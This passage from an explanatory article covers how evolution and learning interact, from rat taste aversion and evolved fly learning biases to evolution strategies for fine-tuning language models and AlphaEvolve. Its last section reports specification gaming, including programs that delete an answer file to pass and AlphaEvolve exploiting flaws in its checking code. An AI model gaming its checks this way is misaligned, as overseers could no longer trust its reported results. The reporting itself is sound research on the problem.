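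In simulations, selection made traits innate more often if they contributed more to fitness, were harder to learn or were needed for other traits. When each step in a sequence was useful only after the earlier ones, the early steps became innate most often. Making some stone tools requires a sequence like this, since the maker has to shape the core precisely before striking off the finished tool. Morgan and colleagues reproduced some of these effects in an experiment with human learners.

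When organisms could also learn from one another, a trait became easier to learn as it became more common, so inheriting it gave less of an advantage. This cultural learning could stop a trait from becoming innate, or even reverse genetic changes that had already begun.

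## What evolution builds into animals that learn

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, an individual stops guessing once its network is right, because the program checks the answer. Animals have no such check. An animal that flees at 26 metres may notice a narrow escape or an empty stomach, but it can't observe its expected number of young. *Learning and evolution* points out that the senses supply a huge amount of information, but that this information shows only very indirectly how well an individual is doing. Learning therefore raises fitness only if the animal inherits some link between what it can sense and what helps it reproduce.

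Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that an animal needs at least one innate way to evaluate the results of its actions in order to learn which actions are good. It could learn other ways to evaluate results, but only by using an evaluation it already had, so the first one can't be learned. Selection can also influence what an animal notices, which associations it forms easily, how its neural connections are first arranged and how they change.

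### Innate reward signals

Hunger and pain are examples of innate reward signals. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, describes hunger in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025). When an animal is undernourished, a group of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, produces hunger and makes getting food more rewarding. The same cells reduce growth, fertility and sensitivity to pain. The animal has to learn where and how to get food, but it doesn't have to learn that food matters.

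Animals feel pleasure in beneficial conditions because their ancestors evolved to do so, not because pleasure is a property of sugar or warmth. This role of selection is easy to overlook. Batali and Grundy note that Baldwin wrote of conditions that are "pleasure-giving and beneficial" as if the two always went together.

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated agents that inherited two neural networks. One chose the agent's actions, and the other rated the resulting situations. These ratings trained the first network, so if an action led to a more highly rated situation, the agent became more likely to repeat it. The researchers did not specify which situations should be rated highly. Agents with misleading ratings learned harmful habits and left fewer offspring, so selection improved the ratings. Learning and evolution together were more successful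 at producing lasting populations than either was alone.

The evaluating network had help, however, because its inputs included the agent's health and energy, which determined whether the agent died or reproduced. Batali and Grundy gave their agents no such clues. In one of their worlds, the agent sees a string of four digits, each 0 or 1, and each of its four actions flips one digit. A string with two 1s adds 1 to the agent's fitness, a string with three or four subtracts 1, and any other string adds nothing. An agent that acts at random gains an average of 1/16 per action. The best average is 1/2, because flipping any digit in a string with two 1s leaves it with one or three, so the agent can gain fitness on at most every other action. Nothing in the string 0101 marks it as better than 0111, so the agent has to inherit a preference for it.

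In some simulated worlds, agents evolved fairly accurate evaluations. Learning populations then did better than populations with only innate behaviour, and more of the good behaviour became innate over the generations. In other simulations this did not happen, so the result depends on the world and on how the agent learns.

The evolved evaluations were also systematically distorted, often in ways that improved behaviour. An animal might similarly benefit from overrating places on the way to food, because it would get some reward for setting out. The best reward signal for a learner may therefore not be an accurate measure of fitness.

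Selection can supply more detailed guidance than a reward. Batali and Grundy describe simulations by Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi in which part of an agent's network evolved to produce target outputs for the rest of the network, as a teacher would. The targets were hard to predict but still useful.

### Taste, illness and shock

A reward signals that something good or bad has happened, but not what caused it. A rat that falls ill may recently have tasted something new, heard a noise and seen a light. If it had to consider every possible cause equally, it would learn slowly and might die before it identified the right one.

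Until the 1960s, many psychologists thought that the same laws of learning applied to every pair of events, so they could discover those laws by studying rats pressing levers or pigeons pecking keys. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) recounts how John Garcia came to doubt this while studying low doses of radiation. Irradiated rats drank less, but only in the radiation chamber, where their water came from plastic bottles instead of the glass ones in their home cages. Garcia suspected that the plastic had changed the taste of the water. When his team added saccharin to the water in the chamber, the rats drank much less of it.

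In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise with each lick. They made some rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection and gave others a shock to the feet. They then tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill mainly avoided the taste, while the shocked rats mainly avoided the light and noise.

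This crossover rules out two simple explanations. If taste were just more noticeable than light and noise, both groups should have avoided the taste more. If illness were a stronger punishment than shock, the rats that had been ill should have avoided everything more. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. His team repeated the experiment with the size and taste of food pellets as the two cues and got the same pattern.

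Both experiments lacked control groups, which left another explanation open. In 1976 Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland suggested that shock might make rats temporarily wary of sights and sounds, and that illness might make them wary of tastes, without the rats learning any connection. Domjan and Van Miller found that this happens. Rats that had just received a shock avoided an unfamiliar light or noise that had never been paired with shock. The effect was gone if the shock came five minutes before the test. Illness similarly made rats avoid saccharin, but this effect was gone six hours later. These reactions suggest that an innate bias can direct an animal's attention towards the most likely kind of danger even before the animal has learned a specific cause.

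Miller and Domjan then tested whether rats also learn selectively. Each rat experienced a single flash of light or taste of saccharin, followed by either shock or illness. The next day it received the other punishment. By the test on the sixth day, all these rats had experienced both shock and illness, so any general wariness should have been the same in every group. The rats almost completely avoided a light that had preceded shock and a taste that had preceded illness. They showed no sign of having learned the other two pairings. Rats can learn to connect taste with shock under other conditions, so the bias makes some associations harder to form but doesn't rule them out.

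In 1982, Gemberling and Domjan reported a similar bias in one-day-old rats, which had had little chance to learn it by eating and falling ill, as adult rats might have. They used texture instead of light.

Attention may also help explain some human fears. A comment on Alex Turner's essay *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) describes a shift in research on the fear of snakes and spiders. On the newer view, people learn this fear rather than inherit it. Their visual system picks out such shapes quickly, which makes people more likely to associate the animals with something frightening.

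### Breeding flies with different biases

Psychologists call such a bias prepared learning. The usual explanation is that taste reliably indicated poisonous food in the rats' ancestral environment, while light did not. But nobody can observe that environment, and such an explanation is easy to invent after the fact. Aimee Dunlap told the University of Missouri–St. Louis that earlier explanations were no more than hindsight (UMSL, 2014).

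Dunlap and Stephens therefore created the evolutionary history themselves, in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (2014). They kept fruit flies for 40 generations in environments where quinine was associated with colours or odours. The populations differed in how reliably each kind of cue predicted the quinine. If odour always predicts quinine and colour is right only half the time, a fly that learns equally from both will often face conflicting cues, so selection should favour learning more from odour.

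As predicted, the flies evolved to learn better about whichever cue, colour or odour, had been reliable in their environment. The researchers set up the environments and let them determine which flies left offspring, as Stephens explains in *Evolutionary explanation for why some lessons more easily learned than others* (2014), rather than choosing parents that learned well about a particular cue.

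This is stronger evidence than the rat experiments that a cue's past reliability can produce a learning bias. It shows that the proposed explanation works in a living animal within a few dozen generations, though it does not prove that the rats' bias arose the same way. Versace and Vallortigara mention a bias in foraging birds that may have a similar origin. Some species learn more readily to move on from a place where they have just found food than to return to it, which would suit a bird that has just emptied a flower of nectar.

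Stephens hoped to find out how the nervous systems of the two kinds of fly differed. According to Cognition on the Wing's *Experimental evolution of cognition*, Dunlap's laboratory later lost its evolved populations when it closed during the pandemic. Researchers will therefore have to rely on data they had already collected or breed new populations.

### Evolved learning rules

Selection can also change how learning works. Most associations form only if the two events occur close together in time, but rats learn to avoid a taste even if they fall ill four to six hours later. Domjan notes that nobody has found learning over such long delays in other situations. The exception makes sense because poisons often take hours to act. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) argues that selection adjusts how fast animals learn, how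 long they remember and how long their sensitive periods for learning last.

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, evolved learning rules directly. Their agents inherited no connection weights. Every agent began life with random weights, which changed at each moment according to this rule:

Δw = η × (A × x × y + B × x + C × y + D)

- Δw is the change in the weight of one connection.
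- x is the activity of the sending unit and y is the activity of the receiving unit.
- A, B, C, D and η are inherited numbers, and each connection has its own set.

For example, let η be 0.1, A be 1, C be −0.5, and B and D be 0. If x is 1 and y is 0.8, the weight rises by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.04. If the sending unit is silent and y is still 0.8, the weight falls by 0.04. This connection becomes stronger when both units are active and weaker when the receiving unit is active alone.

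An evolution strategy adjusted the inherited numbers using each agent's total score, but the agent received no reward or error signal during its life. The rules still turned random networks into ones that could drive a simulated racing car from images of the track. In another task, they made a simulated four-legged robot walk in fewer than 100 time steps. The robot could also walk with a kind of leg damage that had not occurred during evolution, while robots controlled by networks with fixed, evolved weights could not.

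The rules evidently contain a lot of information about the task, since an agent with no reward could not otherwise find out that it should walk. They therefore resemble a programme of development as much as a general ability to learn. They don't solve the genomic bottleneck, because five numbers for each connection take more space than one weight. Palm and colleagues had trouble making many connections share a few rules.

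### Evolving a better starting point

Another possibility is to keep the learning rule the same and evolve the weights from which learning starts. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, call their version of this evolutionary conditioning. It works as follows:

1. Create a population of networks with slightly different starting weights.
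2. Train each network briefly by gradient descent.
3. Score the trained networks and choose parents from the best three.
4. Copy the parents' starting weights, as they were before training, with small random changes. Return to step 2.

Offspring inherit nothing their parents learned, unlike in the experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues. Selection favours weights that are a good starting point for training, whether or not they perform well before it.

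In the first task, the networks had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, an evolved network balanced it for about 5 steps without further training, no better than the 7 steps of an untrained network. But when the researchers tested the evolved network and a successfully trained one on random positions of the cart and pole, the two chose the same direction more often than expected by chance. Midler and Vazquez took this as a sign of hidden learning.

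The second task was to learn facts about plants and animals. Given "canary" and "can", for instance, a network had to answer that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Each network trained for 100 passes through the data before the researchers scored it. The networks' errors did not fall across 4,000 generations. The researchers then took networks from different generations and trained each one until it was more than 99% accurate. A network that had not evolved needed 1,597 passes on average, while one from the last generation needed 148.

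Ordinary networks first learn to separate plants from animals, then birds from fish, and finally individual species. The evolved networks learned to make all three distinctions at about the same time.

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* appeared as a preprint in May 2025. The journal eLife later published it, assessing the study as useful but its evidence as incomplete. In the published reviews, one reviewer asked how much selection contributed to the results and wanted a comparison with a single network that alternated between brief training and random changes, without any competition. Another reviewer thought the method was a rediscovery and cited two earlier studies, from 2018 and 2020, that had combined evolved starting weights with gradient descent.

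Random mutation might explain much of the faster learning. In the second task, the original weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01. Without any selection, 4,000 generations of such changes would give the weights a standard deviation of about 0.63 (0.01 × √4,000), roughly ten times their original spread. Larger starting weights can make small networks of this kind learn faster and separate all the items at once. Comparing the evolved networks with a population that mutated for 4,000 generations with randomly chosen parents would test this explanation. Without that comparison, the study is weak evidence that selection prepared the networks to learn.

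### Rewarding a concept the animal has yet to learn

Selection can easily attach a reward to sweetness, because the nerves that carry taste develop in predictable places, but attaching one to being admired is much harder. A person has to understand a remark before it can feel like a compliment, and that depends on learned language and learned knowledge of the people involved. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes compares what a person knows to a large unlabelled data structure and asks how particular states of it could trigger innate reactions, a question he calls the symbol grounding problem. A person's genome can't specify which neurons will represent a particular acquaintance, because it was fixed before the two met.

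Imprinting shows how animals may solve a simple version of the problem. A gosling has to follow its own mother, but the genome cannot contain a picture of her. Byrnes proposes the following mechanism, though he admits that he hasn't read the research on imprinting deeply:

1. An innate visual circuit responds to anything roughly like a mother. It is not very selective, since goslings will also imprint on boots and boxes.
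2. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, whenever this circuit responds, it sends a teaching signal to a second circuit, which learns to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at.
3. After that period the teaching signal stops, so the second circuit keeps what it has learned.
4. The second circuit's output goes to a fixed place in the brain, where it produces a reward for staying near the object.

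The genome has to specify only a crude detector, a time window and some wiring, and the young bird learns from experience what its mother looks like. The domestic chicks described earlier approach face-like patterns without having seen a face, which shows that birds inherit crude detectors of this kind.

Turner doubts that such methods extend to abstract concepts. The essay compares the genome to a programmer who wants an AI system to value trees but can't know in advance where in its network the concept of a tree will form. Similarly, the genome can't specify a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death, cheating or someone's higher status. It can connect a circuit that responds to cute faces to the eyes, because retinal cells are in predictable places. Turner concludes that the genome supplies fairly simple rewards and learning machinery, and that human values develop from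 these through experience.

Turner argues that the genome can't rely on concepts forming in roughly the same place in everyone, because the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. If caring about other people depended on a circuit wired to the usual location, people born blind should lack it. Turner gave only a 4% chance that the genome could detect whether someone is thinking about other people. The estimate for several interesting mental events of this kind later rose to 8% and then fell to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of the concept of innateness. But Lehrman's argument gives little support for the lower figure, because it doesn't show that development can't connect an innate reaction to a learned concept.

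Byrnes agrees with much of this, including that people learn their concepts from scratch, but he thinks specific innate circuits underlie social desires such as the wish to be liked or admired. He argues that children want admiration from a very young age, that the desire seems to exist in all cultures, and that it varies between people as sensitivity to pain does. These observations are suggestive at best, since people can also learn traits that are universal or that vary between individuals.

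His proposed solution relies on indirect cues. Seeing someone punched in the stomach produces brain activity that partly overlaps with the activity of being punched. The overlap sends a weak signal to the brainstem, which would normally make the observer cringe. Innate circuits could use such signals to detect what another person is feeling without having to locate the concept of that person. A circuit for envy, for example, might produce a negative reward whenever the signals indicate that someone else is happy and the observer is not.

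Both accept that the genome can use cues from the senses, but they disagree about whether such cues can identify abstract social situations reliably enough to support a dedicated instinct. One commenter on Turner's essay points out that the examples of imprinting raised in the discussion rely on things the senses detect directly, and asks what cue could reliably identify being cheated. Another commenter argues that Turner overlooks signals from inside the body. Animals had circuits for hunger, fear and aggression long before they had a large cortex. If the cortex learns partly by predicting the activity of those circuits, a learned concept such as a dangerous-looking person with a weapon will already be connected to fear. This is plausible, but the commenter offers no experiment showing this for abstract concepts. Imprinting is good evidence that the genome can attach a reward to a particular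 learned object, but there is no comparable evidence for admiration or cheating.

### When a reward no longer matches fitness

An indirect cue works only while it accompanies whatever made it useful. A gosling that hatches beside a boot gets the same reward for following the boot as for following its mother, but the boot will not lead it to food or protect it. Another possible example, from the comments on Turner's essay, is that people seem not to be sexually attracted to those they grew up with. This normally prevents inbreeding, but it fails for close relatives who grew up apart.

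Suppose that an animal inherits a liking for sweetness and learns to eat whichever available food is sweetest. The numbers below are invented.

| Food | Sweetness | Young raised on this food alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 2 | 1 |
| Fruit | 6 | 3 |
| Newly arrived berry | 8 | 0 |

Before the berry arrives, the sweeter food is also the one that lets an animal raise more young. An animal that eats leaves and fruit equally raises two young on average, while one that has learned from its reward eats only fruit and raises three. After the berry arrives, an animal that eats all three foods equally raises 1.3 young on average, while the learner eats only berries and raises none. The learner still correctly learns which food is sweetest, but sweetness is no longer a good guide to fitness, so the better it learns, the fewer young it raises. An animal with a fixed preference for fruit would still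 raise three young.

A second innate signal can correct the first. If the berry makes the animal ill within a few hours, the animal may learn to avoid the taste, as Garcia's rats did. If the berry only reduces fertility, the animal feels nothing that could change its behaviour. Only selection can then correct the behaviour, by favouring any animals that find the berry less pleasant or avoid it for some other reason.

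## Building agents by search instead of training

An engineer who builds an artificial agent can choose which parts come from selection and which from learning. All of a network's weights can be set by an evolutionary algorithm and then stay fixed, or they can be set by gradient descent, as in most language models. The engineer can also combine the two methods, for example by evolving a robot's body and training its controller. The best choice depends mainly on the resources each trial takes and how much the engineer can learn from the agent's score about how to improve it.

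### From pole balancing to video games

Early neuroevolution dealt mostly with small networks. Its best-known method is NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. NEAT evolves a network's wiring together with its weights, starting with networks that have no hidden units and adding units and connections by mutation. Each new connection carries a number that records its origin, so crossover can match corresponding parts of two networks. Similar networks form a species and compete mainly with one another, which gives a new structure time to improve before it has to compete with the whole population. One test was to balance two poles on a moving cart with no information about their speeds. NEAT needed about 33,000 trials, while an earlier method that also evolved wiring needed 840,000. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning.

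In 2017 Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI compared their evolution strategy with A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method, on 51 Atari games. After an hour on 720 processor cores, the evolution strategy scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. A3C had trained for a day on fewer processors, so both methods used about the same total computation. The evolution strategy needed three to ten times as much experience of the games. Its main advantage was that it could use many processors at once. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 11 hours on 18 cores and in 10 minutes on 1,440, so 80 times as many cores made the search about 66 times faster.

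Later that year, Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues at Uber showed that an even simpler method could handle networks with four million weights. Their genetic algorithm made randomly changed copies of the best networks, without crossover or an estimated slope. On 13 Atari games it did about as well overall as the evolution strategy and two reinforcement learning methods, and each method did best on some of them. The genetic algorithm took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, whereas one of the reinforcement learning methods took a week or more. On a few games, the best of many random networks beat the trained ones, so some games were probably easier than researchers had assumed.

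### Evolved bodies that learn to move

Gradient descent can adjust the strength of a connection, but it can't easily be used to choose how many legs a robot should have, because that number changes in whole steps. Agrim Gupta and colleagues therefore combined learning with evolution in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021). Their evolutionary algorithm varied the number, size and arrangement of a simulated animal's limbs. Each body received a new, untrained network, which reinforcement learning trained for five million steps. The algorithm repeatedly compared four trained animals and made a mutated copy of the body that performed best. The copy inherited nothing that its parent had learned. One run trained about 4,000 bodies and took roughly 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

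Within about ten generations, the average training time needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved. The researchers had not selected directly for learning speed, but training stopped after five million steps, so a body that was easier to control would usually score better. Some of the evolved bodies were more stable or used less energy, which left the controller less to learn. Gupta and colleagues regard this as a form of the Baldwin effect. It fits the broad definition, since learning influenced which bodies evolved, but walking did not become innate, because every controller still had to learn it from scratch.

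Some populations evolved on flat ground, some on hilly ground, and some on hilly ground where they also had to push a box. When the researchers trained new controllers on unfamiliar tasks, the bodies from the hardest environment generally learned best. An engineer who wants an adaptable robot may therefore do better to evolve its body in varied conditions than for one simple task.

### Evolved and learned layers in one world

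Ge and Cheng (2026), in *Neuroevolution Arena*, varied which layers of a neural network evolved and which learned. Their simulated world holds up to 10,000 cells, each with its own network. The first layer processes what the cell senses, and the later layers choose an action, such as reproducing into a neighbouring space. In one version, all layers evolved by mutation and crossover. In a second, the first layer evolved and the later layers changed through reinforcement learning. In a third, all layers learned. In the two versions with learning, offspring inherited some of what their parents had learned, so the experiment does not test the Baldwin effect.

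A cell's score depended mainly on how long it lived and how often it reproduced. With the smaller of two network designs, the version that only evolved scored about 150,000, the version that only learned scored 299,000 and the mixed version scored 335,000. The ranking changed when Ge and Cheng froze the networks and made populations compete for space. Small networks that had only evolved then won 11 of 15 comparisons, more than any other kind, but large ones that had only evolved won 2 of 15.

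The experiment cannot show which method is best. Each version had only three training runs, and just 4 of the 15 pairings had the same winner in all three. Freezing the networks also removed any benefit from learning during the contest, and Ge and Cheng report software faults that affected training. But the results show that an agent's training score can be a poor predictor of how well it will do against other agents.

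### Fine-tuning language models with an evolution strategy

Until 2025, researchers had mostly applied evolution strategies to networks with at most a few million weights. Language models have billions, and estimating the slope accurately takes more trials as the number of weights grows. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) nevertheless used the method to fine-tune (further train for a particular task) seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Each step used only 30 copies of a model, with random noise added to every weight.

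The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The baselines were two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and gradient descent makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The evolution strategy did better than both methods on every model. It raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO, with the same number of scored answers. The smallest model improved from 0.1% to 14.4%, while reinforcement learning left it below 1%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had too few good answers to reinforce, whereas adding noise to the weights could produce a model that gave better ones.

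Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, got a different result with the same evolution strategy program and another implementation of GRPO. They tested two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Both studies trained the same two models on Countdown:

| Model | Study | Evolution strategy | GRPO (best setting) |
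|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The two studies differ mostly in their GRPO scores. On the Llama model, GRPO's score more than doubled from the first study to the second, while the evolution strategy's score hardly changed. On the Qwen model, both methods scored higher in the second study, but GRPO improved far more. Differences in how the studies measured accuracy could explain part of this. Still, much of the advantage that Qiu and colleagues found for the evolution strategy may have come from a weak GRPO baseline.

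A third comparison came out nearly even. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 100 steps, the evolution strategy was 0.6 to 3.6 points ahead of GRPO on three of the four tasks and 6.8 points behind on chemistry. After 300 steps, it was ahead on all four.

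### Why the evolved models forget

The evolution strategy changed the models far more than GRPO did, and they got worse at some tasks they weren't being trained on. In Abdi and colleagues' experiment, performance on Countdown stopped improving after about 200 steps, but accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense kept falling, eventually by about 10%. When Hoy and colleagues trained their model on the four tasks in turn, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. However, the model got slightly better at following instructions with the evolution strategy and slightly worse with GRPO.

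Hoy and colleagues explain the large changes as a random walk. Most directions in which the weights can move have little effect on the score for the task, so nothing keeps the weights from drifting in them. For a step size α, *d* weights, *T* steps and *N* copies per step, the expected length of the drift is:

distance = α × √(*d* × *T* / *N*)

In the first task, α was 0.00075, *d* was about 4 billion, *T* was 100 and *N* was 30. The formula gives a distance of 87, and the weights moved 87.3. With GRPO, they moved 1.0. After all four tasks, or 400 steps, the formula gives 173 and the measured distance was 173.0. The weights therefore moved almost exactly as far as they would have if the scores had been random numbers. Only a tiny part of this movement was useful, but it raised accuracy on Countdown from 20.5% to 75.1%.

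This also helps explain how 30 copies can be enough for billions of weights. If only a few directions matter for the task, errors in the others lower the score only slightly, though they can still damage abilities the score doesn't measure. By the formula, using 100 times as many copies would cut the drift to a tenth.

### Larger populations

Large populations used to be impractical for big models because every copy needed its own full set of random changes. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that meant 16.8 million random numbers per copy. EGGROLL, the method in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, can instead multiply a column of 4,096 random numbers by a row of 4,096, so each copy needs only 8,192 random numbers to change every weight in the table. The copies can then share most of their computation, which makes training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights.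 Although each copy's changes follow a very restricted pattern, the sum of the changes over many copies is not restricted in this way.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that for a table of this size, this shortcut increases the variance of the estimated slope by only about 0.1%, provided that the score changes roughly in a straight line over the range of the noise. They also constructed an artificial example in which the average update moves away from the best solution, so the method isn't guaranteed to follow the slope when the noise is large.

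*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* compares EGGROLL with GRPO on Countdown, using a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion weights. On the same hardware and in the same time, EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy and GRPO 23%. This was partly because EGGROLL does not have to store what backpropagation needs, so one processor could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. Recurrent models suit EGGROLL particularly well. On transformers, the standard design for language models, the two methods performed about equally. Kaya and Hashemi later modified EGGROLL to score each random change once instead of testing it together with its opposite. With equal training time, the new version did significantly better than the original in 11 of 14 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

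In a harder test, the EGGROLL researchers used an evolution strategy to train a small language model from scratch, with weights that were all whole numbers between −128 and 127. Its error in predicting text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer with the same number and width of layers trained by gradient descent. But the evolution strategy used a population of more than a million and about 180 times as much processor time. The networks also had different designs, and the baseline used a basic form of gradient descent. The experiment shows that search can train a language model that gradient descent cannot easily handle, but it gives no reason to prefer search when gradient descent works.

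### Programs that language models mutate

Search can also vary the program itself. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe, keeps a population of programs and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a program from the population, along with some others that may provide ideas.
2. Give them to a language model with their scores, and ask for a change to the chosen program.
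3. Run the changed program and score the result automatically.
4. Add the program and its score to the population.

The user supplies a starting program and the code that computes the score. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best published solution about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. One of its programs found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on a 1969 method that needs 49. Google also used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in its data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. According to Google Cloud, another of its programs reduced the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1%. Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, has since announced that AlphaEvolve is generally available to the company's cloud customers.

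Unlike mutations in a fly, these changes are informed guesses, because the language model has learned from a huge amount of human code and mathematics. Program search of this kind therefore combines gradient descent, which produces the source of variation, with selection, which chooses among the results. The language model's weights usually stay fixed during the search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with systems such as TTT-Discover, which also adapt the model's weights to the problem.

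The method works best when checking a solution is much faster than coming up with one. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They usually evolved programs that search for a solution, and gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. One slow request to a language model could then lead to millions of fast checks. On one fairly simple problem, beating the published result cost only a few dollars in requests. Human guidance also helped. On another problem, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions once the researchers told it that such constructions were possible.

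It is less clear how much the evolutionary part contributes. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues analysed 121 runs of four similar systems on 16 tasks. The most common change adjusted a number in an existing program. Structural changes were less common but more likely to improve the score. About 30% of the lines added in a run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The best program was typically four to six changes away from the starting program, so most of the 100 attempts in a run did not lead to it. Pelleriti and colleagues also cite a study in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems. Much of the success may therefore come from a capable language model and a reliable way to check its work. One successor, *CodeEvolve* (2025), gets good results for its cost from models whose weights are public.

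### When to search and when to train

If the score changes smoothly with the weights and the engineer can compute its slope, other methods rarely outperform gradient descent. Computing the slope by backpropagation usually takes about as much computation as running the network three times. If 1,000 parameters affect the score, an evolution strategy needs about 2,000 runs for even a rough estimate of the slope.

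Some systems have no usable slope, such as programs, the number of a robot's limbs, and networks with whole-number weights. Spiking networks also lack one, because their units either fire or stay silent, as real neurons do. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies EGGROLL to spiking networks. In other cases, the score is hard to train on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy because its score depends on how a model's answer relates to a separate answer about its own knowledge, which ordinary training on individual examples doesn't easily capture.

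Reinforcement learning does not need a smooth score either, so the choice between it and search is closer. As a rough rule, if the only reward comes at the end, search becomes competitive when the number of parameters that affect the score is smaller than the number of random choices the agent makes before the reward. For example, a language model that writes a thousand words before it receives a score is a good candidate for search if only a few hundred directions in its weights affect that score. Search is poorly suited to a robot that receives a useful reward at every step.

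The number of parameters that matter depends on what the agent can already do. Fine-tuning with 30 copies worked because the language models had already learned most of what they needed by gradient descent. The network trained from scratch did best with over a million copies and much worse with only two.

Search also needs quick trials, preferably many at once. Testing 30 copies at each of 100 steps takes at least 3,000 trials. If each trial lasts a minute, a single physical robot needs 50 hours, but 30 simulated robots running in parallel finish in 100 minutes. The computers running the simulations need to exchange little data, because each can recreate the others' random changes from a short code and sends only its score.

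Some agents must also work at the first attempt, because a mistake would destroy them or harm someone. Either search or training can prepare an agent for this before it is used. A colt can't inherit what its mother learned, but an engineer can copy trained weights into any number of new robots. The choice between the two methods therefore still depends on the earlier conditions. Search has a particular advantage only when the competence has to come from something gradient descent can't easily adjust, such as the body.

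Combining search and training makes sense when the agent will meet conditions that the engineer cannot predict but the agent has time to learn. Search can set what stays fixed during the agent's life, and training can adjust the rest, as in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues. This takes a lot of computation, because every candidate must be trained before it can be scored.

### Agents that exploit the score

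Whoever runs an evolutionary algorithm decides what the score measures but not how a design achieves it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, collects cases in which the result was not what the researchers had intended:

- Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move fast. Some grew tall and rigid and simply fell over, which gave them a high speed for the duration of the test.
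- A program meant to repair faulty software had to fix a sorting program. The repaired version returned an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list has nothing out of order.
- In another repair task, the score compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. One evolved program deleted the file and produced no output, so the two matched.

In a fourth case, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to prevent self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself too fast. But the test environment supplied different inputs from the main one. Programs that happened to stop copying on the test inputs passed, and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment. After Ofria made the inputs the same, some programs evolved to copy quickly only part of the time, so some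 still passed. Selection for passing the test was enough to produce behaviour that looks like deception, even though none of the programs had any concept of being tested.

Researchers contributed these stories because they were surprising, so the collection shows that such failures occur in many kinds of system, but not how often. Newer systems have the same problem. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the code that checked its solutions. For example, if the code tested a condition at only some points, a program could meet the condition there and violate it elsewhere. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs on hidden tests from a programming competition. For two of the four systems, programs that had improved on the public tests did worse on the hidden ones in at least 30% of the problems.

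A score can also be accurate and still leave out something the designer wanted. In the BotPrize contest, which ran from 2007 to 2012, computer-controlled players of a shooting game tried to pass as human. One team first evolved its player to get a high game score. The player ran at full speed while shooting with perfect accuracy, which human players rarely do, so judges recognised it easily. The team then limited the player's accuracy and its ability to multitask. In 2012 the judges took it for a human more than half the time.

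### Whether gradient training avoids the problem

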